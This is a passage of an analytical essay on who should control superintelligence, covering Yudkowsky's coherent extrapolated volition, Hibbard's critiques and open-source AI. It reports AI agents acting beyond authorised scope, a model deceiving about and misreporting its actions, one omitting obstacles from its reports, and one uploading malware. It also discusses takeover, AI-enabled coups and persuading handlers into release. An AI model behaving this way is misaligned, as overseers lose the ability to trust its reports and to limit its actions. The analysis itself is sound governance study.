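The two gains are equal when the chance of control is 75 per cent, the same figure as the average value of a controlled future in points. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction would value a controlled future at only 50 points on average, so ownership would become the bigger concern once control was more than 50 per cent likely. Alexander would set the threshold much higher. He preferred constitutional government, but he wrote that a world run by Google, with a superintelligence's help and plenty for everyone, did not belong on the same scale as the probable destruction of the human race. If we give that world 90 points, ownership is the bigger concern only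 when control is more than 95 per cent likely. Two people can therefore agree about the odds of control and still disagree about whether ownership is the bigger concern, because one finds tyranny more tolerable.

The calculation treats control and ownership as independent, but whoever owns an AI also decides how long to test it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in late 2026 that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. If he is right, ownership matters even when control is in doubt, because it determines who makes those choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that builders can make the risks much worse, but complained that Amodei had merely asserted that good practice and some caution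 could make them acceptable. The complaint seems fair, because the fact that carelessness can ruin a project that might have been safe doesn't imply that enough care would make a superintelligence safe.

### What developers could control in 2026

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed incidents in which their models took unapproved actions on other organisations' systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some of these models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported in October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

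In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users what it had done.

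According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it remained hard to balance persistence against staying within bounds. Persistence is useful when an agent meets an accidental obstacle, such as a broken link, but it is a problem when somebody put the obstacle there on purpose.

The evidence that developers lose control as their models improve is mixed, however. In one of OpenAI's tests of how models behave when operating a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes, in which the model acts against its makers' intentions, fell from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports these figures and adds that OpenAI found the newer model's written reasoning harder to monitor.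 GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article relaying interviews by the news site Axios, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic found some unreleased models harder to control. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that, when researching new models, it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

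Nearly all of this comes from developers, who have their own interests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety, but that commercial considerations also matter a great deal because cheaper rivals threaten the big American laboratories. This is a good reason to be cautious about warnings that could lead to rules against those rivals. Commercial interests explain less well why a developer would cancel a product or tell a hundred organisations that its agents have misbehaved.

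In 2026 the leading developers could not reliably keep their models within authorised limits, but they could still discover many of the failures, pause training and withhold a model. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was roughly like Google patching Maps. Alexander was worried about an AI strong enough to resist being patched, and nobody is known to have one to test. A lower rate of bad outcomes doesn't settle whether builders could control such an AI either, because tests measure behaviour only in the situations that testers choose. The evidence counts against the assumption that builders get obedience automatically, but we can infer little from it about whether they could control a superintelligence.

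### Ruling with imperfect control

A would-be ruler may not need reliable control, or at least not for ever. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat control as a matter of degree. They define a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, between AI systems' ability to do things that matter and the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, as they acknowledge, so the formula is shorthand. They point out that the gap can widen for some time while existing safeguards remain adequate.

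A ruling group could stay in power within that margin for years. Suppose a junta uses AI to run its police and tax offices, and the systems obey for a decade before they stop. The people would have lived through ten years of dictatorship, and would take little comfort in the machine later displacing the dictators too. The junta would also have made its own fall more likely by dismissing officials who might refuse its orders, since they could have run the country without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process for humanity as a whole, in which people hand over authority, gradually lose influence over events, and finally have no realistic way to take that authority back.

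Seizing power also does not necessarily require the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Alexander were discussing. The AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe depend partly on machines that can replace soldiers and officials. These machines would not have to be perfectly obedient, because human soldiers and officials aren't either. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that harm through human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

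Alexander thought that a government would probably act once it noticed somebody a quarter as powerful as itself, so a challenger would need an AI that could defeat the army before the government could respond. This is a reasonable argument about a company, at least one that cannot hide what it has, but it does not help against a president or a general, who already commands the forces that are supposed to respond.

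### If somebody solves the control problem

Progress on control would make rule by the builders more likely. In the example with even odds of good and bad use, raising the chance of control from 10 to 90 per cent raises the chance that the owners end up ruling from 5 to 45 per cent. Control also gives people a stronger motive to seize the AI, because a machine that obeys its holder is worth stealing, nationalising or going to war over, while one expected to kill its holder is not. The control problem is still worth solving because extinction becomes much less likely, but progress on it makes the political problem more urgent.

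Yudkowsky saw that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail at the end, just as most successful revolutions fail at "being nice" and go on to wreak havoc. But he had some hope that the skill needed to solve control would come with a certain modesty. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to succeed and therefore afraid of their own mistakes. They might ask what advice they would give an atheist American programmer to stop him from ruining the future. The American would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so they would have to find advice that both sides could accept, such as taking all of humanity's wishes into account, and then follow it themselves.

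Yudkowsky excluded anyone like "Dennis", his name for a person who thinks he should own the world. That is a large exclusion, because the person who solves the control problem might not be the one who gives the orders. Dennis could hire the careful programmers, buy their company or read their published work.

Someone well short of a Dennis can also have too much authority. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argued that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

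## What moral burden falls on the builders, and can they hand it back?

Jackson's complaint about OpenAI would apply on a much larger scale to the builders of a superintelligence, because somebody has to choose what the machine will try to achieve. Early writers saw four problems with leaving that choice to the builders: they have no special right to make it, they may get it wrong, they will be strongly tempted to favour themselves, and the result may be impossible to undo.

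### Why the choice is a burden

The point about rights comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that the programmers of such an AI are "ordinary shmucks" and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. They would have the job because they were good at programming, which gives them no more authority over other people's futures than a surveyor has over where two countries put their border. Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a mailing-list reply to Hibbard, had already applied the idea to whole societies. He wrote that it would be no fairer for one civilisation to leave a permanent mark on the next billion years than for one person to do so. On this view, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would not quite settle who has the right to decide, because people not yet born could not take part.

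A builder with every right to choose could still choose badly. Yudkowsky complained that other people's proposals for AI morality usually came down to a few great principles, and that nobody asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He was worried about mistakes that hardly anyone can see at the time. Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus within living memory, and something we do every day may horrify our descendants just as much as that horrifies us. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. Solving the control problem doesn't help with this kind of error, because an obedient AI would carry out its builder's mistake.

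In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard argued that power over AI could corrupt the people who hold it. In a specialised society, experts act as agents for others, as when officials make laws for voters or directors run companies for shareholders, and any agent can serve himself instead. Hibbard thought that AI's designers, and the leaders who control their resources, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everyone so deeply. But neither law nor public opinion recognises them as humanity's agents, so they may feel no such duty, and those who do will still face intense temptation. He argued that the few people who control nuclear weapons have reasons not to use them, since doing so would destroy productive capacity and their own legitimacy, whereas selfish use of AI would destroy nothing its owners value and would make them stronger.

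The word "agent" may be too strong. A car maker affects everyone on the road without representing them. It has to build safe cars, but it doesn't have to ask pedestrians where the cars should go. Hibbard's argument requires builders to have a duty to represent people as well as a duty not to harm them, and the size of AI's effects does not obviously create a duty to represent. His argument is stronger for a superintelligence than for an ordinary product, because whoever sets a superintelligence's goal is choosing a future for everyone.

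Bostrom made the argument from irreversibility in the 2003 paper. He pointed out that the designers would specify the original motives of something that might become unstoppably powerful, and argued that it would keep those motives. An agent that wants X has a reason not to become an agent that wants Y if it sees that the change would make X less likely. Bostrom offered this as reassurance that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but the reasoning applies equally to one whose designers got its goal slightly wrong. He feared, among other outcomes, a false utopia, a world that looks good to us now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

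His argument assumes a machine with one clearly defined top goal. He doubted that humans have such a goal, and developers do not write one into today's language models, so the argument applies less clearly to those models. If it does apply, each of the other problems becomes much worse. Elected governments make moral mistakes and contain corrupt people, but voters can remove them.

### What would Fred want?

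With coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky tried to give the choice back. The builders would make an AI that works out what humanity would want, instead of one that follows the builders' own principles. A year earlier, Bostrom had similarly proposed asking a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had more intelligence, better memories and a very long time to think about it.

Yudkowsky explained "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B. To extrapolate someone's volition, the AI would estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up further in the company of other people. Suppose Fred also wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but tells himself that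 Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be appalled at himself if the hatred faded. The AI would not count the wish to kill Steve as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such an estimate. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are today. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.

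The AI would then look for where people's volitions agree, counting strength and clarity as well as numbers. In his example, a weak and muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but if we rated strength out of ten, sixty people with a preference of strength 1 would add up to 60, and ten people with one of strength 8 would add up to 80.

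Objections would also count for more than requests. In Yudkowsky's example, our very distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Two days after writing these rules, he came to think that they would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design, and he demoted them to a guess about what a good future society might use. He left both versions in the essay, so it contains a fairly detailed account of how agreement might count and a note that it may not belong in the starting design.

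### A starting procedure and its judge

Yudkowsky wanted only a starting design because he did not trust himself to write a finished one. The purpose of coherent extrapolated volition was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Humanity's volition might choose a legislature, a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

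This also explains why he rejected a simpler plan, in which the AI grants each person's wishes separately. A collective process could later decide to give everyone a private sphere. But once everyone had one, nobody could redraw the boundaries without overriding somebody, so any mistake the programmers made in drawing them would be permanent.

Before irrevocably starting the process, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The judge could not ask for changes, because Yudkowsky thought that adjusting a running process to get a better answer would amount to taking over the world: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the judge refused, the programmers could try another reasonable design, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts. He put their influence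 at 1.6 bits, the information in a choice among three options (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Choosing one person out of eight billion to rule the world would take about 33 bits.

The number of bits measures how finely the programmers can steer, but not how much each choice matters, since one bit is enough to decide whether a superintelligence runs at all.

The judge's job might also be impossible to do well. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He was sure that a good future would horrify us in places too. The judge would have to distinguish moral progress from moral disaster, an ability he thought the programmers lacked. The judge would also know only what the AI presented. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might talk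 its handlers into releasing it even if it ran on an isolated computer and could communicate only through a text screen. Yudkowsky accepted that a Last Judge would be hard to set up safely and left open whether the design would need one.

### Advice that an enemy would accept

Yudkowsky argues that this procedure is fair mainly through a thought experiment in which cautious al-Qaeda programmers look for advice that an atheist American would also accept. They might begin by telling the American not to trust his present opinions, and to consider what he would think if he knew more and had grown up further with the rest of humanity.

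The terrorists would still worry that this wiser American kept too many of his old errors. They would want him to consult other people as well, and since he would not agree to consult only Muslims, they would have to settle for everybody. Because only about a quarter of the world was Muslim by Yudkowsky's reckoning, they would also ask him to extrapolate far enough that, they expect, everyone would see the truth of Islam. Both sides would let humanity's nearer volitions decide what to do about wishes too distant for anyone today to understand. When the terrorists followed the same advice, they could not check that the result would be Muslim.

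The agreement is fragile because both sides accept the procedure partly because they expect to win. If the terrorists came to believe that better-informed people would abandon Islam, they could keep supporting the procedure only if they were willing to be wrong about Islam itself. Yudkowsky saw this danger, and if a Last Judge was necessary, he wanted the terrorists to set up plenty of safeguards so that they would keep expecting Islam to triumph and not be tempted to meddle.

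A believer might also object that the procedure is not neutral, because it assumes that people approach moral truth by learning and thinking. Yudkowsky's answer was that if some scripture is the source of all goodness, a humanity that knew more would discover this. That should satisfy someone who thinks reason leads to faith, but someone who thinks faith depends on grace or obedience could reply that no amount of intelligence would supply it.

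Some of his readers rejected the exercise. They agreed that they would want al-Qaeda to consult all of humanity, but saw no reason to do so themselves, since they were right and al-Qaeda was wrong. Al-Qaeda would reason the same way. A rule for builders has to work even for people who are confident but mistaken, since they can't tell that they are mistaken.

### The programmers still decide

Yudkowsky admitted that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers would have to define what it means to know more or to be more like the person you wished you were. He allowed that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final arrangements, each best by its own standards, and that the programmers' choice among them could shape humanity's whole future.

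In his defence, builders cannot avoid deciding, because if they do nothing, they leave the matter to whoever builds next. He also expected their choices to concern mathematics and training methods, not questions like whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine, so they could not easily tell which option would favour them. This is a good answer to the charge of corruption, because people can't rig a procedure if they can't predict what it will do.

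The procedure does less for legitimacy, because nobody would have asked the rest of us whether we wanted it. Yudkowsky thought that direct voting should come later, once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, which means that votes would count for least when the stakes were highest. He was modest enough not to claim that the outcome would have any moral authority, and he felt free to disagree with it, but people usually want more than modesty from an arrangement they have to live under.

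### Who counts?

Yudkowsky proposed to start from every human being alive and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Some humans are hard cases too. A six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an adult, and an AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn the baby into something very strange. He wanted everyone's wishes about babies to count, not just the baby's. People with advanced dementia raise a similar problem.

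Critics have suggested a smaller group, such as scientists with Nobel prizes. A few hundred minds would be easier to study than eight billion, and they would probably agree more. But scientific talent is little evidence of kindness, and a small group may share the same blind spots. Yudkowsky had already rejected a related idea, giving more weight to wise and kind people, because the programmers would have to define wisdom and kindness. He called that "taking over the world by proxy". If everyone is included, the programmers don't have to rank people, which is an advantage even if most people are not especially wise.

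Including all humans still ranks humans above other animals. Bostrom thought that many other sentient creatures should probably share in a superintelligence's benefits. Under Yudkowsky's plan, chimpanzees would depend on human goodwill for their share, though they already depend on it today.

Some humans might be in a similar position. Yudkowsky considered that only 20 per cent of people might turn out to care about fairness. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them, or might exclude the 20 per cent from later decisions. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because doing so would impose his own list on everyone. He thought the most a builder could properly do was appoint a judge with an off switch. His refusal is consistent, but he was asking minorities to accept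 a great deal. Existing democracies protect some rights from majorities because the people who wrote their constitutions did not trust majorities with those rights.

### What if there is no answer?

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that humanity's wishes would converge. A prediction about the future is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no single volition that fits them all.

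Yudkowsky was hopeful, partly because he thought many disagreements rest on factual mistakes that would disappear if people knew more. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. If Israelis and Palestinians wish each other harm, their wishes conflict, whereas Martin Luther King's goodwill towards everyone agrees with Gandhi's. He offered no evidence that this describes what most people would want after reflection. Hibbard was less hopeful about hatred. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) discusses how to turn human values into goals for a machine, and Hibbard thought the hardest part was that some groups want to subjugate or destroy others. He suggested that builders might need "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes. Somebody would then have to decide which wishes to remove, which would return the moral burden to the builders.

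But people may not need to agree about very much. Yudkowsky thought the AI might provide only "emergency first aid", such as preventing extinction, and leave humanity to work out the rest. People are much more likely to agree on preventing extinction than on how to live. For emergency measures, it might be enough to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree.

If even that failed, the AI would shut down. Hibbard asked how this would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky suggested fallbacks, such as extrapolating an idealised human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, but these require the builders to define "ideal" and "nice". A shutdown that is safe for one careful project can leave a careless one free to build a superintelligence, and nothing in the design of an AI can prevent this.

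### Taking the builders' word for it

If the builders announce that their AI has worked out what you would want if you were wiser, and it is not what you want now, they might be right, their program might contain a mistake, or they might have rigged it. You would have no obvious way to tell which, because Yudkowsky thought the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning. He feared people would start asking it for answers instead of working out their own philosophies.

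He had good reasons for distrusting this kind of claim from a human. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition over Fred's protests. He thought an AI calls for different precautions because it lacks our evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. But humans would build the AI and make the announcement, so many of the reasons for distrusting the politician still apply.

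Builders could do most of the checking before they started the AI. Yudkowsky's general rule was to trust no part of the system until you have seen that it works better than you do. Outsiders could help check if the builders published the design and the tests, which is roughly what Hibbard wanted when he called for open-source AI. Outsiders would have a fair chance of catching a crude fraud, such as a definition of "humanity" that included only the shareholders, but much less chance of catching a subtle mistake in how the AI predicts what billions of people would think after decades of reflection.

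### Hibbard's question about enforcement

Even a perfect procedure won't help if the people who first build superintelligence decline to use it. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, criticized the Singularity Institute on this point before the 2004 essay appeared. The institute had written that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". It relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make AI safe. Hibbard answered that companies would design their AI to pursue profit and governments would design theirs to pursue military and political power. He thought only a strong public movement and an agency to monitor development could force them to do otherwise.

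Yudkowsky replied, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any values could give it fair ones, and that anyone who didn't would be killed by their own AI. He could not write rules that would make an ignorant builder safe, and he thought enforcing friendly AI on an unwilling builder was hopeless. He also rejected six assumptions he attributed to Hibbard, including that AI is a tool that amplifies its users' goals, that everyone's AI improves gradually and at about the same rate, and that government workers can tell whether a design is safe by looking at it.

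So far, AI has developed more as Hibbard assumed on the first two of these points. It has improved over years, several companies have similar systems, and people use those systems for their own purposes. Yudkowsky has been more accurate about inspection, since neither officials nor the company that made a model can read its morality from its design. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), from the same thread, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the key division was between people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a gradual one. That seems right, since Yudkowsky himself wrote that he might treat the issue as ordinary politics if AI could not rapidly improve itself and officials could understand the choices in dispute.

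In 2005 Hibbard thought the institute had little chance of beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the Pentagon. If it did beat them, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whom the government ordered to keep his work secret after he applied in 1977 to patent an encryption device. In *Open Source AI* he asked how the institute's strict constraints could be enforced "if not by the force of government", and whether the institute meant to create an AI that took control of the world before governments could react.

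The best argument on Yudkowsky's behalf is that a law against unsafe superintelligence would not help a well-meaning company make a safe one, because nobody knows how. But a law can require a company to wait, let inspectors in or stop. Officials don't need to understand what a machine values to use these powers, which would give careful builders more time. In his 2003 reply, Yudkowsky mainly discussed rules for building AI correctly and said little about rules for delaying it.

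The institute had moved some way towards Hibbard's view by 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, told him the political problem was "a Very Hard Problem" too, and he was not sure whether it was harder than the technical one. He suggested persuading a few leading researchers to change course, or getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though this might start an arms race. He doubted that educating the public would lead to wise decisions. Hibbard pointed to the movements for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control, which had succeeded even though the public were not experts.

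### What developers promise now

No developer has tried to extrapolate humanity's volition. The leading companies write down how their models should behave and train the models to match. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed of these documents, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), whose named authors include several Claude models. It resembles the lists of principles that Yudkowsky distrusted, but it includes some of his precautions. Anthropic mostly prefers cultivating judgement to laying down rules, promises to revise the text, and says that parts of it may look "deeply wrong in retrospect".

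Anthropic also instructed Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the people seeking power are using a fair process, can be held to account, and are acting openly. If the instruction worked, it would partly restore the check that defeated Kapp in 1920, when officials refused to carry out his orders.

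The instruction probably works better against a rogue employee or a customer than against the company. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* puts human oversight above Claude's other values for now, because training is imperfect and people may need to correct a model with bad values. Claude may object or decline to take part, but it should not undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it. Corrupt leaders could try to retrain the model or rewrite the document, and the model would have to judge whether they still had legitimate authority over it. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. The company has specialised models that don't fully fit it, and a would-be ruler might well prefer one of those.

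Training does not guarantee compliance either. At a September event described in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, conceded that Claude does not always follow the constitution. In one case, the Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. The constitution also gives outsiders little to enforce. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that it is a tool for training a model and not a source of legal liability. Hibbard's complaint that the law does not treat builders as humanity's agents still applies.

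Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. This is sensible if the main danger is error, but if it is corruption, easy amendment is a weakness, since Anthropic can rewrite the rule meant to restrain it. National constitutions deal with this by giving the power to amend them to someone other than the government of the day.

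More than a dozen outsiders reviewed the document, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that it is not a constitution in the legal sense, meaning one whose authority comes from the governed. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, raised the question of where the power to confer constitutional authority lies. Reviewers can improve a document, but they can't give a company a mandate from people who never chose them.

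Some developers have asked the public how AI should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an OpenAI survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked possible answers from a chatbot. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of it where they didn't. A random sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate a majority to within about three percentage points, so the size of the survey matters less than who chose the questions and what OpenAI did with the results.

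An earlier experiment gave the public a larger part in drafting the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained a model on the statements that won broad agreement, and roughly half of the ideas in them overlapped with the company's own principles. The method resembles Yudkowsky's idea of coherence because it keeps what people agree on, but the participants voted on what they already thought. Anthropic remained free to keep its own principles for the models it sold.

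## Would open code and many AIs keep any one owner in check?

Surveys and outside reviews can change how a company's AI behaves, but the company still owns it. The other main proposal is to spread the technology so that no builder ever has the only AI. Supporters think that outsiders who can read an AI's design might catch its builders cheating or making mistakes, and that people with their own AIs could resist anyone who tried to rule them with one.

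### Letting outsiders read the design

In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard relied mostly on people being able to read the design to keep builders in check. He regarded the builders as humanity's agents, and the usual way to stop agents from serving themselves is to let the people they represent see what they do. Shareholders read company accounts, for example, and voters can look up how a politician voted. Hibbard thought the law and public opinion would first have to recognise builders as agents. That order makes sense, because publishing a design does little good if a builder can favour himself without breaking any rule.

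An open design might prevent the kind of fraud that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, in which military robots have secret loyalties. A general who wanted such robots would have to hide the loyalty from every programmer who chose to examine the design, as well as from the official inspectors.

Hibbard also wanted many people to search for honest mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that would provably stay friendly however much it rewrote itself. Legg offered a proof that no one can guarantee in advance what an AI will achieve in the world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to guarantee only its intentions. Hibbard thought this reply failed because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. His objection seems to confuse trying with succeeding, since a doctor can be certain to try to save a patient even when no one can be certain the patient will live.

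But his practical advice holds either way. If no proof is possible, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. If somebody produces a proof, others should check it, because mathematical proofs often contain errors. They should also check that the program meets the conditions the proof assumes.

This advice suits ordinary software better than today's models. Someone reading a banking program's code can find the line that sends money to the wrong account. A language model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can reliably find a hidden loyalty by reading them. Outsiders who have the weights can still run any test they like without asking the company, which is a large advantage over using the model through its website. But they may miss a loyalty that appears only in situations they didn't think to test.

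Hibbard expected openness to improve the politics of AI too, because the public would know that they, or experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions. As evidence he cited his own career, in which he released Vis5D in 1989 and two more systems later. He describes Vis5D as the first open-source system for displaying data in three dimensions. None of his fears came true, and the generosity of the people who joined kept surprising him. The mailing lists had some foolishness but no flame wars, while a proprietary system in his university department suffered from mistrust and technical problems.

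He called this evidence anecdotal, though it was strong enough to change his general political attitudes. It shows something about how people treat one another in an open project, but very little about how they would behave with a technology they could misuse to take over a country, since nobody could do that with Vis5D.

### Secrecy and the bomb

Some people think governments should keep the details of powerful AI secret, as they do with nuclear weapons. Hibbard accepted that secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons had arguably done humanity good, but he thought they were poor models for AI because they are useful only for killing and harming people. A small group has little to gain by using such weapons, but it could grow rich and powerful by using AI selfishly. It could also use its AI to stop anyone else from developing AI, which is much harder to do with a bomb.

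The contrast is weaker if we count threats, because a government can gain a great deal from a bomb without dropping it. Alexander pointed out on Slate Star Codex that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its advantage, so sole possession did not lead to domination in that case. Hibbard could reply that a bomb is poorly suited to governing other countries, whereas AI could administer them.

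Secrecy also keeps a weapon away from people who would use it whatever the consequences for themselves, and an argument about what elites stand to gain doesn't apply to those people. Hibbard acknowledged that open designs might help malicious and incompetent people build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that the "good guy" AIs should then stop the harmful ones.

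He expected the right side to win. He thought AI would probably appear first in a liberal democracy, since democracies lead in science and technology. Progress would be gradual, and an intelligence explosion might not come until years or decades after human-level AI. Democratic governments also had far more technological resources than any other institution, so they would win a race in which everyone had the same design. To keep those governments well-intentioned, he wanted a broad public movement for AI that benefits everyone.

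Hibbard was therefore proposing that a democratic government have much stronger AI than anyone else and police the other owners, while voters and open designs kept the government in check. His assumption about resources looks weaker now that private companies build all the leading models, although a government might still take over a company or its data centres.

### The reasoning at OpenAI's launch

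OpenAI's founders put more faith in having many AIs. In its launch statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company whose funders had committed $1 billion. Its founders believed AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". The company said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

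They also wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed as possible, but there are two versions of that sentence. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, quotes it as "as is possible safely". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website. The website now has only "as possible", as does Alexander's quotation from soon after the launch, so it is unclear when the wording changed. The word "safely" makes a considerable difference because someone must then judge how much distribution is safe, and the obvious candidates are the builders.

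Two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex. Musk said some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, rather than have one entity a million times more powerful than any human. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said it would be open source when it did.

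The journalist Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman answered that humans protect themselves against Dr. Evil because most humans are good and can collectively contain the rest. He thought many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, but that nothing could counteract a single supremely powerful AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

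Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* quotes Musk making a similar point in the same interview. If everyone has AI powers, Musk said, no small set of people can have "AI superpower". This is a sensible argument about domination, which depends on relative strength. The only man in a village with a rifle can give orders to everyone else, but he loses that power once every household has one. He can still shoot somebody, however, so the argument applies much less to harm than to domination.

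Altman's comparison with human society leaves out police and courts. Good people usually outnumber burglars, but they rely on these institutions to contain burglary, and a police force is stronger than any one household. Well-meaning people with AIs, even in large numbers, would need a way to notice a threat, agree on what to do and act together.

Altman also told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. A company could therefore start with the same published work as everyone else, add one important discovery, and pull ahead by keeping it secret.

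### Goertzel's case against a trusted few

Ben Goertzel argued for decentralised AGI before OpenAI existed, and worked on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) were strongly sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". One of their reasons is that a closed group may not stay closed, so a group that keeps AGI secret because it trusts itself also has to trust whoever takes over from it. Somebody might subvert its leaders, outsiders might seize the project by force, or a member might defect for money, power or after a quarrel.

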